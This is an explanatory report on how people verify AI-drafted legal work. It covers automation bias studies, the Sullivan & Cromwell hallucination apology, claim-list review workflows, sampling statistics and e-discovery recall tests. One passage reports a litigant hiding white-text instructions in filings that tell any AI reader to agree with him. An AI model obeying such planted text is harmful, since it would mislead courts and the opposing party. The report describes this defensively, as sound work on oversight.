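Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestions instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had an automated aid that announced important events and recommended responses. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges noticed 97 percent of them. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when these contradicted the gauges, which they knew to be accurate.

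A claim list can lead a reviewer not to look for false claims that aren't on the list, and to accept a false claim that comes with a convincing explanation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes automation bias partly to people's preference for mental shortcuts and partly to their belief that the system's judgment is better than their own.

In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that participants who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer of these errors. Lawyers have this advantage over students in a laboratory, because they must answer for the briefs they sign. It is unclear how much this protects them, since doctors also answer for what they send and still miss errors.

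A more recent experiment recorded what people do when they accept false answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people, mostly students, limited time to take a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip, using a chatbot whose answers contained planted falsehoods. The people who accepted more falsehoods tended to skip the instructions at the start, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated over a false answer, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted it. Those who accepted fewer read the task carefully first and often changed text after pasting it. Careful people may be more likely both to read the task first and to catch falsehoods, so the experiment doesn't show that making people read first would help them catch more.

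### Errors that seldom appear

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. The first two columns below give their results, and the last shows what those rates would mean for 1,000 pictures.

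| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | Missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

When tools were rare, the volunteers stopped searching sooner. Their miss rate more than quadrupled, but they missed over 90 percent fewer tools because there were so few to find. If legal review works the same way, then as models make fewer errors, reviewers will miss a larger share of them, but the finished briefs will still contain fewer errors.

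If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, experiments with many planted errors make reviewers look better than they are. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 22 percent of the drafts the physicians reviewed contained an error. *Flow-by-Flow* cites rates of 1.47 percent for hallucinations and 3.45 percent for omissions in AI-written clinical summaries, and argues that errors this rare go unnoticed individually but add up over many documents. At those rates, the physicians might have missed even more than two thirds of the errors. Biro and colleagues suspected that seeing mostly good drafts had made the physicians less vigilant.

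But a volunteer looking for a wrench in a picture can give up after a glance, while a reviewer who has to find the number of days in the Bramble opinion can't honestly finish the row until she finds it. I expect the rarity of errors to matter less for that kind of check than for a general instruction to look for problems.

### One approval after another

Attention also declines over a session. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

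Software developers do a similar kind of review when the coding agent Claude Code asks for permission to run a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that they miss anything, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

To measure how often reviewers miss errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

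Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop in detection, since people who approve everything quickly might also get through more requests. Even so, a detection rate of 17 percent near the start is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

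Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either turned off Claude's permission requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command. Users were much more willing to say no when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than errors, but people at least stop to think about a plan. A list of 200 claims with identical "confirm" buttons is more like the permission requests.

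### Expertise and time

Reviewers without expertise tend to notice errors that are obvious from the text. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who had encountered hallucinations, 58 percent said they recognized them mainly by poor content. A well-written summary that misstates what a court held gives no such sign.

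Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) considered misleading summaries harder to detect than obviously wrong citations. One described asking a legal research product whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The answer sounded reasonable but cited a case that didn't support it. The lawyer discovered this by reading the case, which suggests that expertise helps most when it makes reviewers suspicious enough to open the source.

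Experts can miss errors too, as the physicians did. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced airline pilots made the same kinds of automation errors as students. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it.

Even experts need time to find errors. The Los Angeles court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a default judgment request, checking more than a dozen requirements across about 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. The court had granted all six. Law students working alone rejected 73 percent of the cases with such defects. They had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, while the court's attorneys had more experience. It's impossible to separate the effects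 of the extra time and the checklist, but both seem more useful here than experience.

Competing work can make reviewers miss as many errors as a short deadline does. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people who monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks missed many of its failures, but they caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only job. Floyd also had competing work, as he added his quotations during breaks in another trial.

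### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, a co-head of the firm's restructuring group (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026), wrote to the judge to apologize for AI hallucinations in the motion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces most of his letter.

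The firm allowed lawyers to use generative AI only after they had completed two training modules, and it tracked who had finished them. It trained lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything." Its office manual required them to check every answer and citation from an AI program independently, for substance as well as form. Dietderich admitted that the people who prepared the motion had not followed these policies.

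The firm also had a general procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone had used AI. That review missed the hallucinations, along with other errors that apparently came at least partly from people. When the firm rechecked its other filings in the case, it found clerical errors and a citation that confused a section of the bankruptcy code with a procedural rule, none of which it attributed to AI.

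So one check didn't happen and another failed. More training on hallucination might help with the first problem, though these lawyers had already had that training. It would do little for the second. Dietderich didn't say whether the citation reviewers had opened the cited cases or only checked the citations' format. An emergency motion leaves little time, but he didn't offer that as an excuse.

Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. According to the legal journalist David Lat, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, Boies Schiller had made its own AI error the year before and later failed to catch errors in a filing by its co-counsel. A reader who has no reason to trust a draft may be better at catching its errors.

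Williams describes a similar failure in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. He argues that such policies require verification but don't specify how much checking a particular tool and task need.

### Can a human check make the result worse?

Reviewers who miss this much might do more harm than good. The evidence usually cited for this is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to be less accurate than the better of the two when that was the AI, and more accurate when it was the person. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the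 time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the AI systems in them are obsolete. But as models improve, more tasks should resemble the hotel reviews. Goh and colleagues found this pattern in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Physicians working through written cases scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

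The arithmetic behind the objection is simple. Suppose a share *a* of a model's claims is true, and a reviewer rejects a share *d* of the false claims and a share *f* of the true ones. Accepting everything would be right with probability *a*. Her decisions are right more often than that only if

*d* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If 96 percent of the claims are true, a reviewer must be more than 24 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one for most of her rejections to be correct. Hardly anyone in the experiments comes close to that ratio.

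Accuracy treats accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one as equally bad. Suppose a reviewer rejects 75 percent of false claims and 8 percent of true ones, close to the rates for people who had the full article in CSIRO's display experiment. If 40 of 1,000 claims are false, her decisions are about 91 percent accurate, compared with 96 percent if she accepted everything. Yet she lets through only 10 false claims instead of 40. She also rejects about 77 true claims, which someone then has to check again. Rejecting a true claim in a brief usually means more work, while rejecting a correct diagnosis means giving a wrong one.

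### A second opinion and a source check

The physicians in Goh's trial and GPT-4 had the same case descriptions, so when a physician disagreed with the model, it usually made sense to trust whichever had better judgment. A reviewer who opens the Bramble opinion has new evidence, because she can read what the court wrote. She can see that the opinion gives the landlord 14 days even if she is no better than the model at law in general.

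Research on overreliance supports treating the two tasks differently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Comparing a date with a highlighted quotation takes seconds, much less time than finding it in 55 pages.

The default judgment experiment is the closest test of this on legal documents, because the assistant linked each recommendation to the filings. The table shows the share of correct decisions on each requirement.

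| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proved, and suit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
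| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The AI did better than unaided students on every requirement, so adding students should have made the results worse under the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. Results got worse on only one of the seven requirements. The gains on the other six were small and not statistically significant, so the students did no clear harm and may have helped a little. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that unaided students had answered correctly.

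The students saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, which may have reduced the benefit. The assistant also ran on GPT-4.1. A much stronger model would leave students fewer mistakes to catch but just as many opportunities to overrule a right answer.

The objection is strongest where software already checks well and a person can overrule it. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 (89 percent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. If the testers had been able only to add refusals, the two together would have stopped 943 commands. If the testers had made the final decision on every command, they would have stopped 143.

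The testers caught only about 5 percent of the 116 commands the software missed, compared with 15 percent of the ones it blocked. Commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too. Legal reviewers are likely to have similar trouble finding errors in claims that have already passed a good automated check.

A lawyer still has to review a brief before signing it, but the evidence suggests that a reviewer who wants to overrule a failed text match should have to point to the words in the opinion.

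### More code, less human review

The best evidence that less human checking can be harmless comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for completed code changes per engineer to double within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

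Reviewers couldn't keep up. Each handled about twice as many changes as before, and review became thinner.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers reverted, or undid, fell slightly. One would expect it to have risen if human review had been stopping many serious errors. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to make a bug fix than to add a new feature.

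This is evidence that quality doesn't collapse when people check less. It's weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary, because AI reviewers took over much of the work and the company never tried going without both human and AI review.

The share of reverted changes is also a coarse measure. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo it rather than repair it. According to He and colleagues, reverts miss many defects and outages, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. Rapid growth in output can also hide a problem. If a company makes 100 changes one month and 150 the next, five reverts of the first month's changes are only 3.3 percent of the second month's total. Even when the share is stable, failures increase as output grows, and the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times.

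Errors in code are also easier to discover than errors in a brief, because people run code. A bad change may fail a test or crash in front of a customer, and then someone looks for the cause. A misdescribed holding causes no such failure. If the judge in the tenant's case accepts the motion's description of Bramble and opposing counsel never reads the decision, the error stays in the record, and a firm that counts only the corrections it has to file will not count it as one its reviewers missed.

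## How should a legal team organise the checking and test whether it works?

A firm that learns of its errors only from judges and opponents can't know how many it has filed. It needs a procedure that stops a brief from being filed until every claim is confirmed, and tests that estimate how many false claims still get through.

### How lawyers verify facts now

For *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI* (2026), Han, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 lawyers who work on deals, contracts and compliance rather than lawsuits. Fifteen said they have to understand the client's aims and the relevant law before they verify anything, because these determine which facts matter. They then compare the client's documents with public records, such as company data on the Chinese platform Tianyancha, and interview people who know the business. For a stock market listing or a large investment,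 they may also visit the site.

Fourteen of the lawyers complained that public records are scattered across many platforms. One pointed out that when a platform updates late, a missing entry could mean either that there is nothing to find or that the record hasn't been published yet. Thirteen said companies may present even their public disclosures in a flattering way.

Most of the lawyers already used AI to get oriented in an unfamiliar industry, suggest search terms or write a first draft. They were much more reluctant to use it to verify facts. Some said tracing an AI's citations to the original documents could take longer than doing the whole check by hand. Fourteen worried about giving a model confidential documents.

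They wanted software to attach a source, with a date and a link or screenshot, to every factual statement. A claim list can easily include these, and the date matters because a registry entry can change between the check and the filing. One lawyer also wanted information from official websites to carry a mark such as "credibility 99%". That seems less useful, since an official registry may show only what a company reported about itself.

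Ten of the 18 people interviewed had practiced for a year and a half or less. All 18 were describing their own habits, and they may be less orderly at work than they said. Han and colleagues recommend that software require explicit human confirmation before a lawyer adopts an AI's way of organizing the evidence, and that it let the lawyer return to the original documents.

### A brief with 80 claims

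Suppose Ms. Teasel's motion against her landlord has grown into a brief with 80 checkable claims and 12 cited cases. Four people work on it: an associate who drafts it with a model, a second associate, a paralegal, and the partner who will sign it.

| Step | Who does it | What happens | What stops the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checks | Paralegal | A lookup finds 11 of the 12 cases, and she finds the other in a second database. A text search finds an altered quotation. | A case that nobody can find |
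| Claim list | Both associates | The model lists 64 claims. The second associate marks claims in the draft without seeing the list, and adds 16. | A sentence with no row and no reason for leaving it out |
| Assignment | Partner | She puts a name beside every row, but never the drafter's. | A row without a name |
| Comparison with sources | Paralegal, second associate and partner | They open the sources and reject seven claims. | A blank decision |
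| Correction | Drafting associate | He deletes two of the rejected claims and rewrites five. | A rejected claim still in the draft |
| Recheck | Second associate | A program compares the two versions, and the changed passages produce nine new rows. | A changed sentence without a new decision |
| Sign-off | Partner | She reads the whole brief and approves one version of it. | Anything still open |
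| Filing | Paralegal | A program confirms that the file is the approved version. | A mismatch |

If a row is still blank at the deadline, the partner should cut the passage or ask the court for more time. Nobody else should be able to override the block, because exceptions will soon become routine if anyone can grant them.

The paralegal compares dates, names and quotations with their sources. The second associate reads most of the cases, and the partner reads Harlow and Bramble herself, since the argument depends on them and some courts expect the signer to know the main authorities firsthand. Before anyone gives the model Teasel's lease or bank records, the partner has to confirm that Teasel allows it. If Teasel refuses, the paralegal can list the claims about those documents by hand.

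Reviewers should get their sources independently of the draft. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes Arbuckle v. Tanner, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers ordered their own transcript and found 39 discrepancies, then asked the transcriber and learned that this person had never worked on the earlier transcripts. Nobody could have discovered that by rereading the transcripts in the file.

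A document can also contain text that a model reads but a reviewer can't see. In another case Hopkins describes, a man representing himself hid instructions in his filings, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. Before giving a model the landlord's filings, the team should extract the plain text and have a person look at it.

The recheck matters because a correction can leave a false claim in place, as it did in Leiske. The same error may appear in other documents. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the firm's motion, petition, declarations and other papers. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code,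 so statutes need rows as well as cases. When a reviewer rejects a claim about Bramble, the paralegal should search everything else the firm has prepared in Teasel's case for the same claim.

Checking a document doesn't help if someone then files the wrong version. *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal, 2026) arose from a filing with fabricated authorities. According to Hopkins, the lawyer said he had found them in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version without them, but the uncorrected draft reached the court anyway. To prevent this, the partner can approve a file together with its hash, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing even a comma changes the code, and the program then rejects the file.

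The team keeps the completed list, the prompts, both versions of the draft, the software's results and the passage each reviewer relied on. People produce most of this record as they work, so keeping it takes little extra time.

### What the checking costs

The minutes listed in the table for each kind of claim are assumptions. A team should replace them with its own figures after timing how long it takes to check a few briefs.

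| Kind of claim | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cited case exists | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| A quotation is exact | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| The record contains a fact | 24 | 3 | 72 |
| A case is still good law | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| A case supports a proposition | 16 | 12 | 192 |
| A legal judgment is sound | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| All claims | 80 | | 408 |

The paralegal spends 100 minutes on the first three kinds, and the lawyers spend 308 minutes on the rest. Searching the draft for missing claims might take another 45 minutes, the nine new rows 46, and the partner's final reading 45. The total is 544 minutes, or about nine hours.

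Perfect software for finding cases and matching quotations would save only 28 minutes. Nearly half of the listed time goes to reading cases to see whether they support the brief, so a display that opens each opinion at the right passage could save more. If it cut each reading from 12 minutes to 8, the lawyers would finish about an hour sooner.

Nine hours may be more than the model saved in drafting. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of writing but adds fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced employee. But using AI does not add all of the nine hours, because a lawyer who writes a brief herself also has to read the cases, usually while researching. The fair comparison is between the total hours for a brief written with the model and for one written without it, both checked to the same standard.

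### Which claims to check first

A claim's expected harm is *p* × *h*, where *p* is the chance that the claim is false and *h* is the harm it would do in the filed brief if it were. Dividing the expected harm by the minutes needed to check the claim shows roughly how much harm each minute of checking could prevent. In the table, the partner has estimated the chances and scored the harm from 1 to 100.

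| Claim | Chance it is false | Harm | Minutes | Expected harm | Expected harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bramble exists | 2% | 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Teasel received the notice on April 5 | 10% | 40 | 3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| The quotation from Harlow is exact | 5% | 40 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Bramble is still good law | 2% | 100 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Bramble requires 30 days' notice | 6% | 100 | 12 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
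| Teasel's building has 24 apartments | 5% | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last column gives a sensible order of work because it puts quick checks first. There is no point in spending 12 minutes on what Bramble requires before spending one minute finding out whether it exists. But the column ranks the 30-day rule fifth, even though that claim has the highest expected harm, so a team working down the list could run out of time before checking it.

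Expected harm is therefore a better guide to who should check a claim and whether a second person should check it too. The partner should read Bramble herself and have the second associate read it too, while a single check by the paralegal is enough for the number of apartments. The team will have to guess at first how likely each kind of claim is to be wrong. After a dozen briefs, it can instead use the share of each kind that its reviewers have rejected.

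Anthropic's legal department uses a model to label problems in marketing drafts as low, medium or high risk before a lawyer reviews them. Turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours. The lawyers still read every blog post and use the labels to decide where to concentrate, and a legal team should use its own ranking the same way.

### When a sample is enough

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. Documents that fit a demand are "responsive." In Schulte v. LinkedIn, LinkedIn let Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, make the final decisions about which of 204,444 documents were responsive, and had people check samples. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, report that a federal magistrate judge in California treated this like any other method of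 review.

Sampling makes sense in discovery because reading every document would cost too much and the law doesn't require it. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that the federal rules require a reasonable search in proportion to the case, not a perfect one. If a document turns up late, the party can usually still hand it over.

The signer's duty covers every authority in a brief. If a brief cites 12 cases, a single invented one can bring a sanction even if the other 11 are real. A Florida appellate opinion published by FindLaw describes a duty to determine that authorities support the propositions they are cited for, whether or not anyone used AI. With so few cases to check, the team also has little to gain by skipping some.

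The mathematics of sampling points the same way. Suppose a share *p* of a very large set of claims is false. The chance that a random sample of *n* claims contains no false ones is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a reviewer checks *n* random claims and finds no errors, the team can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3/*n* of the whole set is false. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three. With 60 claims checked and no errors, the limit is about 5 percent. Lowering it to about 1 percent would require 300 claims without an error.

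Five percent of 4,000 claims is 200 false claims. The rule also assumes that the reviewer catches every error in her sample. If she catches only 75 percent of them, the limit rises to about 3/(60 × 0.75), or 6.7 percent.

Teasel's brief contains only 80 claims, so the team would learn more from checking 60 of them than the Rule of Three implies, but 60 still wouldn't be enough. If two of the 80 were false, there would be about a 6 percent chance that both were among the 20 unchecked claims, and the team would be taking that risk to save a quarter of the work.

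### How many errors remain

With coverage *c* and detection rate *d*, the number of errors left in a brief that started with *E* is

*E*(1 − *cd*).

Suppose 10 of the 80 claims are false. The model listed 64 claims, so its coverage was 0.8. Without the second associate's search, the list would contain eight of the false claims on average. Reviewers with a detection rate of 0.75 would catch six of those. Of the four remaining errors, reviewers would have seen and accepted two and never seen the other two.

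| Coverage | Detection rate | Errors left out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

Looking for missing claims may be a quicker way to reduce errors than reading more carefully. The second associate searched for 45 minutes and added the 16 missing claims, which lowered the expected number of errors from 4 to 2.5.

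The formula assumes that the drafter correctly fixes every error that reviewers catch. If he fixes only 90 percent of them, the first row of the table becomes 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9), or 4.6. The recheck of changed passages is meant to catch the errors he didn't fix correctly.

### Measuring detection and coverage

The team can't get *c* and *d* from its policies. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) distinguishes checklists from tests of whether people actually notice an AI system's errors. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has had training and knows that people trust AI systems too much. Sullivan & Cromwell tracked who had completed its AI training and could probably have ticked both boxes.

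Reviewers' confidence isn't a good substitute for a test either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defect. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed it, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Planting known errors measures *d* directly. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a version of this for science: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, introduce one known change, and see whether the checker can locate it and quote the evidence. A legal team could do the same with its old briefs:

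1. Choose a brief whose claims two people have already confirmed, and keep an untouched copy.
2. Change a few claims, for example by turning 30 days into 14, attributing a dissent's words to the court or dropping a condition from a holding.
3. Give the brief and its claim list to reviewers who haven't seen it, with the time they would have for a real one.
4. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer points to the words in the source that contradict the claim.

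Testing reviewers on altered copies of old briefs avoids the risk of filing a planted error. The planted errors should resemble mistakes that current models make, since obviously fake cases would make everyone's scores too high. They should also be few, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to audit. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in an ordinary review and 90 percent when someone tells them that the brief contains errors, they can find the errors but usually aren't looking hard enough. More training in how to read a case would then help less than more time or fewer rows per session.

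Small tests give only rough estimates. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 51 to 91 percent. If they catch 75 of 100, it runs from about 65 to 83 percent. A small firm will have to combine its results over a year or more. It should repeat the test when it changes its model or software, because the errors will change too.

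A legal team can estimate how many false claims a reviewer missed by having a second person check the same claims without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Suppose each reviewer finds six false claims, and four of them are the same. The second reviewer's six serve as a rough sample of all the false claims, and the first reviewer caught four of those six, or two thirds. This suggests that the first reviewer's six are about two thirds of the total, which would be nine. Together the reviewers found eight, so about one remains. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same difficult cases, which is likely when they share training and habits.

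Ahmadia and colleagues recommend this kind of blind check for document review, followed by a second pass in which the checker sees the original decisions and reconsiders any disagreements. They also advise logging every decision the checker changes. They report that in ordinary human review, a senior reviewer commonly rechecks 5 to 15 percent of each person's documents. A legal team could recheck a similar share of confirmed claims, chosen at random, along with all the claims that decide the case.

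Someone who hasn't seen the claim list can measure *c* by marking every checkable claim on a few random pages of the draft. If she marks 30 and the list contains 24 of them, coverage is about 80 percent, though with so few claims it could plausibly be from 61 to 92 percent. She should also look for unstated assumptions in the draft.

### The discard pile in e-discovery

Lawyers who work on e-discovery, the search of electronic documents for discovery, have argued for years about how to test for what they missed. A common method is to sample the discard pile, the documents set aside as not responsive. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that turns out to be responsive. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that were found in the review.

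People often confuse a low elusion rate with high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents, 100,000 of them responsive. The review discards 900,000, and 5 percent of those are responsive. That low elusion rate still means 45,000 missed documents, so the review found only 55 percent of the responsive ones.

In many reviews, software ranks the documents, people read those near the top, and nobody reads the rest. If the team then samples only the unread documents, it won't find relevant ones that a person read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which sampling only the unread documents suggests a recall of 76 percent, while sampling the read documents too gives 37 percent. Its author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who usually want more checking of what the other side hands over.

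This also happened in practice when the law firm Redgrave had Relativity aiR and a 24-person team using older software review the same 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the team's sample of its discards contained no responsive documents, which implied a recall of 100 percent. But when an expert read a random sample of the whole collection, the team's estimated recall was 64 percent.

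The AI tool's recall was 88 percent. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that the tool's workflow took about 18 hours of attorney time, compared with 1,123 for the team. Of the documents the tool selected, 29 percent were responsive, compared with 39 percent of the team's. Keeling co-wrote the study and was writing on the blog of Relativity, which sells both products. Cameron, an independent analyst, still considers the study serious work.

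The expert first marked 73 documents in his sample as responsive. When he later saw the AI's reasoning for 151 documents on which they disagreed, he changed ten to responsive and six more to borderline. Cameron notes that no second expert judged whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him. When a legal team's two reviewers disagree about a claim, a third person should settle it from the source, without reading a model's argument first.

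A team testing a claim list should sample both the text that has no row in the list and the claims that reviewers confirmed. A test that looks only for missing claims would repeat the Redgrave team's mistake, because it couldn't detect false claims that reviewers had confirmed. Rechecking rejected claims is less urgent because it finds wasted work, not errors left in the brief.

A federal court in Washington, D.C., used similar reasoning in August 2026. Berman (2026) reports in *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied* that the parties had agreed to sample documents marked non-responsive, but the plaintiffs also wanted to sample those marked responsive. The court refused because that sample could show only whether the defendants were handing over too much. It also refused a second check of documents excluded before the review, since the parties had already agreed to sample those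 at the start.

Other judges have rejected a sample of the discard pile alone and required samples of all the groups, as ACEDS describes in two large cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices. In Schulte, by contrast, the judge wouldn't make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency. Parties can also agree between themselves on what to disclose. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes an agreement in James v. Cerebras Systems to share prompts, validation figures and elusion rates. These disputes are about what a party must prove to its opponent. Whatever a court requires, a firm can run the fuller test for its own use.

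### Drafts that lawyers keep

Anthropic's deployment guide suggests that a law firm trialling Claude measure the time saved and how often a lawyer keeps Claude's draft "without a meaningful rewrite." According to the guide, the two measures together help the firm assess whether the trial is working.

The second measure is easy to collect. If lawyers rewrite nearly every draft, the model probably isn't saving them much work. But a lawyer may keep a draft because it is good or because she hasn't read it closely, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

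Consider two invented teams, each of which receives 100 drafts and keeps any draft in which its reviewers find no serious error.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts without a serious error | 80 | 40 |
| Share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch | 90% | 30% |
| Sound drafts kept | 80 | 40 |
| Faulty drafts kept | 2 | 42 |
| All drafts kept | 82 | 82 |

Both teams report keeping 82 percent of their drafts, but the careless team keeps 21 times as many faulty ones. Time saved is also a misleading measure, because the careless team probably finishes sooner and so looks better. If the careful team stopped reading altogether, its share of drafts kept and its time saved would both rise.

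The measure can also mislead in the other direction, because a partner who dislikes the model's style may rewrite an entire draft that was accurate.

Anthropic doesn't suggest that firms rely on these numbers in place of legal review. A firm that uses them to decide whether it can check less should first have someone independent recheck a random sample of the drafts its lawyers kept. A reviewer who missed nothing in 20 kept drafts from each of the invented teams would find, on average, about ten faulty drafts from the careless team and fewer than one from the careful team.
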